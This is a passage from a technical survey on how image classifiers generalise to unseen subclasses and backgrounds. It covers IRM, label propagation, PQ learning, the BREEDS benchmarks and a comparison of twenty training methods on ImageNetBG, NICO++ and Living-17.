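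Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets with human labels are of the second type, because people label the object and not its surroundings. Coloured MNIST also does not test attribute generalisation, since both colours appear with both labels in training. IRM's success there shows that it can discount an unreliable correlation, but not that it can handle a new colour.

Ahuja and colleagues propose preferring the predictor that uses the least information, an idea known as the information bottleneck. In the example with $z$ and $b$, if the background agrees with the animal 90% of the time, a representation that keeps both cues contains 1.47 bits. One that keeps only the animal contains 1 bit and classifies equally well, so the bottleneck discards the background. They prove that this works even when attributes fall outside their training support, provided that the core features stay within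 theirs and the training attributes are a linear function of the core features plus noise.

On an artificial test with three environments, ERM misclassified 42% of examples, IRM 45% and ERM with the bottleneck 0%. The bottleneck has the opposite weakness to IRM, in that it keeps an attribute that is simpler than the core features and predicts noisy labels better than they do. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two methods when it is unclear which problem applies. But the combination was unreliable on the same test, where its error was 0% with three environments and 43% with six.

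### Labels and images from the target

All these methods try to work without any data on the new attribute value. A single labelled photograph of a cow on snow would be enough to choose between rules A and B. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a result by Ben-David and Urner for a setting where the source and target inputs are similar and one labelled target example would be enough to find a perfect classifier. Without target labels, however, the complexity of the set of candidate classifiers does not by itself bound the number of examples a learner needs in this setting.

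Unlabelled target images can help too, but only with an assumption that excludes rules like B. A common approach, used by DANN, is to train features to have the same distribution in source and target. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a standard bound on the target error with three parts: the error on the source, the difference between the two distributions, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. Matching the distributions reduces the difference between them but can leave the combined error large.

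*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) cites a vehicle-versus-person classification task where matching fails. The source vehicles are half cars and half motorcycles, while the target vehicles are 10% cars and 90% motorcycles. Source and target features should therefore differ, and forcing them to match can group some images with the wrong class.

Cai and colleagues propose spreading labels from familiar (source) images to similar unfamiliar (target) ones. They divide each class into components, each with a source part and a target part. One component might contain poodles eating dog food in the source and Labradors eating meat in the target. A teacher classifier is trained on the labelled source images. The final classifier is then trained to match the teacher on the source as closely as possible, while rarely labelling similar images differently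 in either set. Two images can count as similar if one is a slightly altered version of the other, or if a network gives them similar features.

The approach depends on a condition called expansion. For any part that makes up at most half of a component, adding all the images similar to those in the part must enlarge it by at least a factor $c > 1$, unless the result fills the whole component. If the classifier labelled the poodles "dog" and the Labradors "cat", expansion means that many images would have a different label from similar images, which would break the consistency rule. The classifier therefore has to give nearly the whole component one label, and agreement with the teacher on the poodles makes that label "dog".

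The resulting bound on the target error is

$$\text{target error} \leq \max\!\left(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\, 3\right) \cdot \frac{8 r \mu}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is an upper limit on how often the true label changes between similar images. The margin $\gamma$ is how much more often the teacher gives the right label than any particular wrong one on each source component, and $r$ is the largest factor by which a component is more common in the target than in the source. With $c = 1.5$, $r = 2$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.001$, the bound is 16%. With $\mu = 0.01$ it is 160%, which is uninformative. The theorem is more useful for identifying when labels spread correctly than for predicting accuracy.

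The teacher can be wrong on every target image, but each target component must have a counterpart in the source. If Labradors look more like some other animal than like any training dog, the necessary links are missing or lead to the wrong class. Cai and colleagues show that a third, larger set of unlabelled images can connect source and target images that have no direct link, which is one way data from outside the task could help.

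The idea was tested on ENTITY-30, a BREEDS task whose training and test images come from different subclasses. All the models started from features that a network had learned without labels.

| Method | Use of unlabelled target images | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Training on the source only | None | 91.9% | 56.7% |
| DANN | Matches feature distributions | 92.8% | 61.0% |
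| MDD | Matches feature distributions | 92.7% | 64.0% |
| FixMatch | Makes predictions consistent | 90.9% | 72.6% |

FixMatch trains a network to give the same answer for lightly and heavily altered versions of an image. Its 16-point gain fits the theory but doesn't show that the images satisfy the expansion condition. FixMatch also includes techniques that the theorem doesn't cover.

In this theory, the classifier can learn that a Labrador's particular coat and ears indicate a dog, even if no other breed shares them. When images of the new subclasses are available, the safe predictor can use features that not all dogs share. But FixMatch had seen images of the test subclasses, so its accuracy is not evidence about breeds that are entirely new to the model.

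### Declining to answer

A classifier can also avoid mistakes on unfamiliar inputs by not answering. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a study of imitation learning, concludes that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assuming some structure or allowing the learner not to act in some situations.

One formal version is PQ learning, named after the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) presents Rejectron, a PQ learning algorithm that takes labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples and returns a classifier and the set of inputs on which it will answer. As *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains, the aim is low rates of wrong answers on $Q$ and rejections on $P$. Limiting rejections on $Q$ would be more useful, but it is impossible in general because the test inputs may be nothing like the training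 inputs.

PQ learning still assumes that one labelling rule from a known family applies to both distributions. If the family contains rule A but not rule B, a learner may be able to label the snowy photographs. If the family contains both rules, the learner cannot use the training data to distinguish them, and it has to reject the snowy photographs if it must avoid errors.

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives a limit on the cost:

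$$\text{rejection rate on } Q \;\leq\; \text{rejection rate on } P + \operatorname{TV}(P, Q).$$

The total variation distance, $\operatorname{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. If 10% of the test photographs show snow and the rest resemble the training data, the distance is 0.1. A classifier that rejects 2% of inputs like those in training then rejects at most 12% of the test photographs. If all the test photographs show snow, the distance is 1, and the classifier may reject every one. Similarly, if a hospital replaced its only scanner, its classifier could reject every new scan, which would avoid mistakes but provide no diagnoses.

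## Tests on unseen breeds and subclasses: the BREEDS benchmarks

In 2020, Santurkar and colleagues used the four BREEDS benchmarks to measure how often an ordinary network misclassifies a breed of dog it has never seen, which none of these theorems predicts. They grouped many of ImageNet's thousand narrow classes into superclasses. For example, "bloodhound" and "papillon" went into "dog", and "beer bottle" went into "bottle". They then trained networks to predict the superclass, using some of its subclasses for training and others for testing.

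The training and test photographs both come from ImageNet, so the subclasses are the only intended difference between them. A newly collected test set would also differ in how people found and selected the photographs, which can lower accuracy by itself.

### From WordNet to four tasks

WordNet arranges the ImageNet classes in a hierarchy, but some of its groupings, such as "covering", are too abstract. Depth in the hierarchy also doesn't reliably show how specific a category is, since the branch under "dog" is 25 times as large as the branch under "cat". A word can belong to several broader categories, which makes superclasses overlap. One earlier automatic grouping had an "organism" superclass covering the whole animal kingdom and a much narrower "produce" superclass. Its "covering" and "commodity" superclasses shared 49 ImageNet classes.

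Santurkar and colleagues edited the hierarchy by hand. They removed the abstract groupings and moved categories up or down until those at the same depth were about equally specific, which put "dog" at the same level as "cat" and "flower". They also gave every category a single parent and dropped the ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere.

The experimenter picks a depth, and the categories at that depth become the superclasses. A program then draws the same number of subclasses at random for each superclass, leaving out any superclass that has too few. It randomly assigns half of each superclass's chosen subclasses to the source and the other half to the target.

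| Task | Depth | Superclasses | Subclasses of each in source and target | Example from the source | Same superclass in the target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 3 | 13 | 10 and 10 | Birds, including king penguin and quail | Albatross and goose, among others |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 30 | 4 and 4 | Buildings: bookshop, castle, mosque, butcher shop | Grocery store, toyshop, palace, beacon |
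| Living-17 | 5 | 17 | 2 and 2 | Dogs: bloodhound, Pekinese | Great Pyrenees, papillon |
| Non-living-26 | 5 | 26 | 2 and 2 | Roofs: dome, vault | Thatch, tile roof |

Every target subclass is new, so target accuracy measures performance on unseen subclasses alone.

Some superclasses change much more than others between source and target. In Non-living-26, the source computers are laptops and desktops, and the target includes notebooks, which are hardly a new kind of object. But a thatched roof looks very little like a dome. In Entity-30, three of the four source "carnivores" and all four target ones are dog breeds, so that superclass mostly tests new breeds, not new species. Santurkar and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy also varied widely between superclasses. They suggest this may be because some superclasses are broader than others, or because networks are more sensitive to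 changes in some of them.

A random split can also change which traits go with which label. Among the source mammals of Living-17, the clearest example of white fur is the Arctic fox, so white fur is evidence for "fox". In the target set, the foxes are red foxes and kit foxes, while the Great Pyrenees, the white wolf and the polar bear are white. A network that associates white fur with foxes may do worse on these animals than one that ignores colour. BREEDS thus mixes new combinations of familiar traits with entirely new traits, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two.

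### The human baseline

If the two halves of a superclass had nothing visible in common, no classifier could do the task. To rule this out, Santurkar and colleagues gave crowd workers a simplified version. Each worker saw two groups of 20 source photographs, one group per superclass, and then assigned 12 new photographs to one group or the other. Santurkar and colleagues withheld the superclass names so that workers would judge by appearance and not by knowing, say, which animals are crustaceans. They paired every superclass with three others, chosen at random, and three workers did each task.

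The workers were only slightly less accurate on target subclasses than on new photographs of source subclasses. For Entity-30 and Living-17, the difference was within the margin of error. They also did better on these superclasses than on comparable ones from the original WordNet hierarchy, which suggests that editing the hierarchy worked.

The researchers also had their best network, a DenseNet-121, choose between pairs of superclasses, as the workers had. It was clearly more accurate than the workers on source photographs but less accurate on target ones.

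The workers were not given the names, but they could still use prior knowledge, since anyone who sees 20 photographs of bloodhounds and Pekinese will recognise dogs. The study therefore confirms that the superclasses make visual sense to people, but not that someone could learn them from the source photographs alone, as the network had to. Choosing between two groups is also much easier than choosing among 17, and since each superclass was paired with only three others, picked at random, a difficult pair such as dogs and wolves may never have been tested.

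### Accuracy of networks trained from scratch

Santurkar and colleagues trained six network architectures by ERM on the source subclasses. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on new photographs of source subclasses, on target subclasses, and on target subclasses after last-layer retraining with target data. The last column shows how much of the drop in accuracy from source to target the retraining recovered, as a share of that drop.

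| Task | Source | Target | Target after retraining | Share of drop recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% | 58% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% | 69% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% | 75% |

The drops range from 29 to 46 percentage points, far more than the uncertainty of about 1 to 2 points in each target figure. The network still does much better than chance, which is 6% on Living-17, so a good deal of what it learned from bloodhounds and Pekinese applies to other dogs.

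Differences between the tasks are harder to interpret. Broad superclasses contain more varied subclasses, which makes the shift larger, but Entity-13 also has fewer labels and more training photographs per label.

Networks with higher source accuracy also kept a larger share of that accuracy on the target. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) found the same pattern in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained five architectures from random starting weights, so none had seen the target subclasses. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a more modern convolutional network than ResNet.

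| Network | Living-17 source | Living-17 target | Share kept | Non-living-26 source | Non-living-26 target | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.8% | 42.5% | 53% | 63.2% | 30.3% | 48% |
| AlexNet | 86.8% | 53.8% | 62% | 75.7% | 39.8% | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 64% | 84.0% | 45.3% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 89.4% | 57.3% | 64% | 80.9% | 42.9% | 53% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 61.4% | 68% | 84.1% | 46.5% | 55% |

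On both tasks, the higher a network's source accuracy, the larger the share it keeps (before rounding). Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the general trend is clear.

Results for ordinary training have barely changed since 2020. The highest target accuracy on Living-17 was 61.4%, from a ResNet-18, an architecture Santurkar and colleagues also used. The transformer did worst, perhaps because the task has only about 40,000 training photographs and transformers usually need more data when trained from random weights.

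### What last-layer retraining shows

Retraining the last layer raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on Living-17 from 58.2% to 86.0% without changing its features. A linear classifier can therefore separate the new subclasses quite well using features learned from the old ones. Most of the errors came from how the original final layer combined those features. Networks trained entirely on the target subclasses did better still, so the features do have shortcomings. The retrained figures may be slightly too high, because Santurkar and colleagues chose among 13 learning rates by accuracy on the test photographs.

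The result resembles the one on Waterbirds, where the new final layer mainly had to stop relying on the background. In BREEDS, however, the retraining images are labelled photographs of the same subclasses that appear in the test, so the new layer can learn directly that a Great Pyrenees is a dog.

The retrained layer may raise target accuracy by using cues that apply only to that breed. For example, it could treat white fur as evidence for "dog", "wolf" or "bear" instead of "fox". Accuracy would then rise even though the layer had found nothing that bloodhounds and papillons have in common. The experiment therefore does not show that the network had learned core features of dogs but failed to use them.

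A stricter test would split the subclasses into three groups. The experimenter would train the network on bloodhounds and Pekinese, retrain its last layer on Great Pyrenees, and test it on papillons. Cues specific to Great Pyrenees would then help little, so an increase in accuracy would be better evidence that the features include something shared by all dogs.

### Noise, missing patches and altered textures

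Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether training methods that discourage reliance on certain features would help with new subclasses. Adversarial training makes the small change to each training image that most increases the network's loss. Erase noise covers a random rectangle in some of the images, and Gaussian noise adds random variation to the pixels. Stylised training alters the images' textures, which encourages the network to rely on shape. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on Living-17.

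| Training | Source | Target | Share kept | Target after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 92.0% | 58.2% | 63% | 83.4% |
| Erase noise | 93.1% | 59.6% | 64% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial, weaker setting | 90.4% | 55.8% | 62% | 83.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 80.1% | 46.2% | 58% | 77.3% |
| Stylised | 79.2% | 44.0% | 55% | 72.7% |

Erase noise improved target accuracy by 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. Adversarial training lowered target accuracy for this network. With the larger ResNet-50, it raised target accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0% on Entity-13 and from 41.8% to 42.6% on Non-living-26, again within the margin of error. After last-layer retraining, the gain from adversarial training on Non-living-26 was somewhat larger, from 76.6% to 78.8%. Santurkar and colleagues did not tune these methods thoroughly, so better settings might do more, but nothing they tried came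 close to closing the gap.

The most informative result comes from stylised training, which makes a network rely less on texture. Target accuracy fell from 58.2% to 44.0%, and the share of source accuracy kept on new subclasses fell from 63% to 55%. If texture were merely a shortcut, that share should have risen. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that texture may be an important feature for these tasks. That is plausible for Living-17, where fur, feathers and scales help to distinguish dogs, parrots and snakes whatever the subclass.

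Some of the fall is probably because stylised training also lowered source accuracy by 13 points, and weaker networks generally keep a smaller share of their accuracy. The transformer in Su and colleagues' experiments had a similar source accuracy, 79.8%, and kept 53% of it without any change to the textures. So the lower share does not prove that texture matters more for new subclasses than for old ones. But the result is evidence against the idea that removing texture gives the network features that generalise better.

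After retraining with labels for the new subclasses, a linear classifier still reached only 72.7% accuracy using the features from stylised training, compared with 83.4% using the standard ones. The stylised features evidently contained less information about the animals. Whether a feature like texture is a shortcut depends on the classes, and suppressing it to prevent one kind of error may cause another.

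### Similarity and variety of the training subclasses

The four standard tasks assign subclasses to source and target at random. Santurkar and colleagues also made easier and harder versions, using the hierarchy to control how closely the two sets are related. If a dog class contained two hound breeds and two toy breeds, an easy split would put one of each type in the source and the others in the target, while a hard split would put both hounds in the source and both toy breeds in the target.

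Source accuracy was about the same for all the splits, but target accuracy was much lower for the harder ones. A single BREEDS score therefore depends partly on the random split. Retraining the last layer with labels for the target subclasses made target accuracy similar across the splits, so the features were about as useful for distant subclasses as for close ones. The extra errors on hard splits seem to come mainly from using a final layer trained on the source subclasses, which fits distant subclasses less well.

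The number of training subclasses matters too. Su and colleagues tested this on a larger set of 25 broad ImageNet categories, with 383 subclasses in training and 3,872 others in the test. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on some of these categories, which varied in their number of training subclasses.

| Category | Training subclasses | Accuracy on seen subclasses | Accuracy on unseen subclasses |
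|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% |
| Primate | 12 | 94.7% | 62.0% |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% |

After training on 117 breeds, the network recognised nearly all dogs of new breeds. For big cats, it did little better than the 4% accuracy expected from guessing. This difference may not be due to the number of training subclasses alone, because a category with more subclasses may also have more photographs. "Cat" was also one of the 25 labels, so the network could easily have mistaken big cats for cats.

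Su and colleagues ruled out the first of these explanations by keeping the number of training photographs per category fixed and varying only how many subclasses they came from. Accuracy on unseen subclasses was 26.1% with one subclass per category, 35.9% with two, 44.4% with three and 45.8% with four. Accuracy on seen subclasses rose much less, from 79.8% to 85.8%, and hardly changed after the second subclass.

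This fits the earlier example of the rough coat. Training on a smooth-haired breed rules out a rough coat as a sign of a dog, which more photographs of rough-haired breeds would not do. The small gain from the fourth subclass could mean that returns diminish quickly, but each result comes from a single run, and four subclasses are too few to tell.

Su and colleagues also trained networks to name the biological order of a plant, animal or fungus, using 3,427 species in 25 orders, and tested them on another 3,427 species from the same orders. A ResNet-50 scored 76.2% on the familiar species and 63.6% on the new ones, a much smaller drop than on BREEDS. Each order had an average of 137 training species, so a new species is more likely to resemble one that the network has already seen.

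### Confidence on unseen subclasses

Su and colleagues found that confidence fell much less than accuracy on unseen subclasses. On Living-17, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% on source subclasses to 56.8% on target ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. A larger drop in confidence would make the loss of accuracy less harmful, since a system could then pass doubtful cases to a person.

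The change of subclass lowered average confidence by only 8.9 points. Corruptions such as noise or blur lowered it by 19.0 points when applied to source photographs strongly enough to reduce accuracy by the same amount. A photograph of a papillon is as sharp as one of a Pekinese, so it lacks the visible damage that usually makes a network less confident.

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence. Su and colleagues chose the constant using held-out photographs of source subclasses. On Living-17, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the target from 27.6 to 19.6 points. A larger constant would have worked better on the target, but it would have made the network underconfident on familiar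 subclasses. Choosing it also required labelled target photographs.

The network's outputs also could not reliably identify the unfamiliar subclasses. Across the ImageNet-based tests, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of photographs of seen subclasses flagged only 12% to 16% of those of unseen ones. Distance in the feature space worked even less well, because the features of photographs of new subclasses lay slightly closer to the nearest known superclass than those of old ones. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on broad labels pulls all the members of a superclass together, including new ones. This cannot fully explain the result, since the network assigns many new subclasses to the wrong superclass. New breeds are therefore difficult for a classifier that is supposed to decline to answer on unfamiliar inputs.

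### Recent scores and what the models had seen

BREEDS is still in use. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) includes all four tasks and reports results on same and novel subclasses separately. Recent scores are hard to compare because some models saw the target subclasses in pretraining.

Every BREEDS subclass is an ImageNet class, so a network pretrained on the full set of ImageNet labels has already learned to recognise the Great Pyrenees and the papillon as separate classes. It may not have learned that both count as "dog" in the new task, but they are no longer unseen breeds. Pretraining without labels helps less directly, though the network still learns from photographs of the target subclasses.

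*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-class accuracy of 63.0% on Living-17, using a pretrained ResNet-50 with a set of varied classifiers in place of its final layer. The network's average accuracy over superclasses must be at least that high, so it did better than all five networks that Su and colleagues trained from scratch. If the ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, as is common, the comparison is weak evidence of how well it would handle a breed it had never seen.

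Some improvement seems possible without such pretraining. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and used them as classifiers on Living-17 and Entity-30. To classify a photograph $x$, their method adds random noise $\epsilon$ to it and asks the model to predict that noise once for each possible label $y$. It chooses the label that gives the smallest average error:

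$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon\|^2\,\big].$$

Here $x_t$ is the photograph with noise added, $t$ sets the amount of noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a diffusion model has to account for the whole image, so Li and colleagues expect it to learn core features as well as shortcuts.

At the same source accuracy, the diffusion classifiers were more accurate on target subclasses than the networks from 2020, and the advantage was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17. The diffusion models started from random weights, but in Li and colleagues' main experiments they worked on images compressed by an encoder pretrained on other data. If the BREEDS experiments used the same encoder, it may have provided some outside information. Replacing the encoder with a simple encoding fitted only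 to the task's own images reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, but improved accuracy on the tissue images of Camelyon17. The method is also slow because it runs the model many times for each label, and Li and colleagues say it currently requires too much computation to be practical.

Measuring how much pretraining helps with new subclasses requires pretraining data that excludes them. Su and colleagues did this with their 25 ImageNet categories, whose test subclasses are absent from the standard thousand-class ImageNet. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on those thousand classes, kept its features fixed and trained a new classifier on top. The accuracy gap between seen and unseen subclasses was 28.0 points, compared with 30.3 for a network trained from scratch. Pretraining helped more with recognising that a subclass was new. Given one photograph of a seen subclass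 and one of an unseen subclass, the distance between features identified the unseen one 75% of the time, up from 45% without pretraining.

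## Tests on unseen backgrounds, and a comparison of twenty training methods

Backgrounds are easier to experiment with than breeds, because a program can cut an animal out of one photograph and paste it into another. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this with ImageNet photographs. Yang and colleagues later used some of these altered images, along with NICO++ and Living-17, to test whether any of 20 training methods handles unseen attribute values better than ERM.

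### Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs

Xiao and colleagues grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They took 450 test photographs per class, used a program to separate each object from its background, and made several new test sets from the pieces. Mixed-Same puts each object on a background from a photograph of the same class. Mixed-Rand takes the background from a class chosen at random, and Mixed-Next always takes it from a wrong class. Another set covers the object with a repeated strip of its surroundings, so that only background is visible.

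The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the nine broad classes and the other on all thousand ImageNet classes. Guessing would score 11%.

| Test images | Trained on nine classes | Trained on a thousand classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Mixed-Same | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand share these flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background's class. That difference was 14.3 percentage points for the network trained on nine classes and 6.0 for the one trained on a thousand. Across all the architectures, it was 13 to 22 points after training on nine classes and 6 to 14 after training on a thousand.

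Xiao and colleagues also estimate that a network trained on the original photographs needs the background to classify about 35% of them correctly, because it gets those images right in their original form but wrong in Mixed-Rand. The estimate is probably too high, since some of those errors will be due to the rough edges. Xiao and colleagues then searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead. One insect background made the network label 52% of the other objects "insect". These results are for the worst case, and a typical unfamiliar background misleads the network much less often.

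It is unclear why the thousand-class network depended less on backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the same photographs with 144 narrow labels instead of nine broad ones, the difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. A larger drop seemed plausible, since two breeds of dog often share a background and narrow labels might therefore make a network rely on the object. Using sixteen times as many training photographs barely changed the difference, and adversarial training did not help either.

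A network trained on images with random backgrounds was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand than one trained on the same number of original photographs, but somewhat less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the test sets that contained the right object.

### ImageNetBG and the adapted NICO++

ImageNetBG is the version that Yang and colleagues made for their comparison. The training set contains 183,006 photographs from the nine classes with their original backgrounds, and the test set is Mixed-Rand. They regard this as attribute generalisation because the test backgrounds do not appear in the training data.

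That is true of the individual backgrounds but less so of the kinds of background. Photographs of fish often show water, so a dog pasted into water combines a familiar animal with a familiar setting. ImageNetBG therefore tests new combinations of known classes and known attribute values more than it tests entirely new values. It also lacks the Mixed-Same control. In the table above, the network trained on nine classes lost 20.7 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, but it had already lost 6.4 of them on Mixed-Same. Some of the errors on ImageNetBG probably have the same cause as that 6.4-point loss, so they are weak evidence of how a network handles unfamiliar backgrounds.

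NICO++ uses ordinary photographs without any pasting. Its 60 classes and six contexts (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water) make 360 pairs. Yang and colleagues set aside 25 images of each pair for validation and 50 for testing, and trained on the rest. If a pair had fewer than 75 images, they removed it from the training data. The pairs missing from training are therefore those that were already rare in the dataset, which makes the test fairly realistic but leaves very few images for measuring accuracy on them.

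Living-17 works as it does in BREEDS, with 100 test images for each of the 17 classes.

### How the comparison worked

The 20 methods, which include ERM, fall into several families. Some, such as group DRO, give more weight to groups or examples with high losses. JTT ("just train twice") trains one network, finds the examples it got wrong, and gives them extra weight when training a second. Others correct for class sizes. ReSample draws images from every class equally often, and ReWeight gives more weight to images from rare classes. Mixup trains on blends of two images. IRM and two related methods look for features that are stable across attribute values.

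Three two-stage methods train a model with ERM and then retrain its last layer. CRT retrains the layer on data that contain every class equally often, while ReweightCRT balances the classes with weights instead. DFR retrains it on a balanced part of the validation data.

Yang and colleagues applied these methods to 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are choices such as the learning rate. They kept the setting that did best on the validation data and ran it again with three random seeds. They repeated the comparison with attributes recorded in both the training and validation data, in the validation data only, and in neither. In total, they trained more than 10,000 models.

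The results below are for the last and hardest case, where nobody has recorded the attributes. They cover only 17 of the twenty methods, because IRM and its two relatives require recorded attributes. For the other methods, Yang and colleagues had to treat each class as a group, and they chose the hyperparameters by accuracy on the worst class. The figure after ± is the reported variation across the three seeds.

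| Method | ImageNetBG, worst class | NICO++, worst group | Living-17, average | Living-17, worst class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 27.7 ± 1.1 | 5.7 ± 1.5 |
| Mixup | 76.9 ± 0.7 | 30.0 ± 4.1 | 29.8 ± 1.8 | 8.7 ± 1.4 |
| JTT | 77.0 ± 0.4 | 30.6 ± 2.3 | 28.3 ± 1.1 | 5.7 ± 2.2 |
| ReSample | 77.7 ± 1.1 | 30.6 ± 2.3 | 31.4 ± 0.6 | 6.7 ± 1.5 |
| CRT | 78.2 ± 0.5 | 33.3 ± 0.0 | 31.1 ± 0.1 | 6.3 ± 0.3 |
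| ReWeightCRT | 77.5 ± 0.7 | 33.3 ± 0.0 | 33.1 ± 0.1 | 9.3 ± 0.3 |
| DFR | 74.4 ± 1.8 | 38.0 ± 3.8 | 26.3 ± 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.9 |

CRT did best on ImageNetBG, DFR on NICO++ and ReWeightCRT on Living-17. None of them beat ERM on all three datasets, and DFR did worse than ERM on ImageNetBG and Living-17. On Waterbirds, by contrast, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%. Yang and colleagues conclude that recent methods have made no progress on attribute generalisation.

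The paper's summary lists 27.7% and 33.1% as worst-group accuracies on Living-17, but its detailed results list them as average accuracies. The worst class scored 5.7% with ERM and 9.3% with ReWeightCRT, compared with 5.9% for guessing. The summary figures for two of the medical datasets also don't match the detailed worst-group accuracies, so any averages based on the summary figures need caution.

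The methods differed more in how confident they were. On Living-17, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 points for ERM, which suggests that its network was around 87% confident but right 28% of the time. The gap was 34.1 points for Mixup and 13.8 for DFR. DFR was no more accurate than ERM on new subclasses, but its smaller gap would have made its mistakes easier to catch. On ImageNetBG, the gap for ERM was only 5.1 points.

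### How much of the gains could be chance

CRT's lead of 1.4 points on ImageNetBG is about six of the 450 test images in a class. CRT's score is also the highest of many, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The 17 methods gave 13 different results on this dataset because some were equivalent. Suppose the 12 results other than ERM's had varied randomly around 76.8% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The best of them would then have beaten ERM by about 1.5 points on average, roughly CRT's actual lead.

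The choice of hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of method. To find an upper limit, Yang and colleagues also selected hyperparameters by accuracy on the test set. ERM then reached 81.0% on ImageNetBG, 4.2 points more than before, while CRT reached 80.2%. Nobody can select hyperparameters this way in practice, but the result shows that ordinary ERM can do better than CRT's winning score.

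On NICO++, the problem is that some test groups are small. The accuracy on a group of 50 test images must be a multiple of 2%, so it can't be the 25.0% that ReWeight scored in all three runs, or CRT's 33.3%. The worst groups in those runs must have been smaller, and only pairs with fewer than 75 images have smaller test groups. The test set also has 17,483 images instead of the full 18,000, so at least 11 pairs have fewer than 50 test images.

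Yang and colleagues do not report how many images the worst group had, but it may have been just a handful. Two runs at 33.3% and one at 25% would average 30.6%, a score that JTT, ReSample and one other method all share. If a group has only four images, classifying one more of them correctly raises its accuracy by 25 points. The 3-point difference between ERM and DFR is well within that kind of variation. (The variation of 0.0 for CRT is less telling than that for ReWeight, since CRT's three runs may have shared the same features.)

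If the worst group was smaller than 50, it was one of the pairs removed from training, so NICO++ does measure what it is supposed to, though very imprecisely.

DFR refits its final layer on validation images, which in NICO++ include the missing pairs. It may therefore have learned from groups that were supposed to be new, but this probably doesn't explain its lead. When attributes were known, DFR could balance the validation data by group, which should have given the missing pairs more weight, yet it scored only 23.7%.

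The largest gain is on Living-17, where ReWeightCRT gains 5.4 points of average accuracy across 1,700 test images. The choice of test images alone can't explain a gain that large, but results also vary between training runs. All classes in Living-17 are the same size, so ReSample amounts to ERM with a different random order of images, yet it scored 3.7 points higher than ERM, which makes ReWeightCRT's gain less impressive.

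Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained from random weights, also did far worse than it should have. It reached 27.7% on new subclasses, while the same architecture reached 58.2% in Santurkar's experiments and 56.8% in Su's. A likely reason is that Yang and colleagues used training settings designed for pretrained networks. Their learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01, whereas Xiao and colleagues started at 0.1 and also randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured their training images. A method that improves a poorly trained network from 28% to 33% might add nothing to one that already reaches 58%.

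These results make a large benefit from any of the methods unlikely on ImageNetBG, where the measurements are the most precise, but one of the methods could still have a small benefit. The other two datasets provide weaker evidence.

### Why reweighting could not help

Methods that correct for class sizes give each training example a weight that depends on the size $n_y$ of its class. With $n$ examples in $K$ classes, the usual choice is

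$$w_y = \frac{n}{K\,n_y}, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{y_i}\,\ell(y_i, f(x_i)).$$

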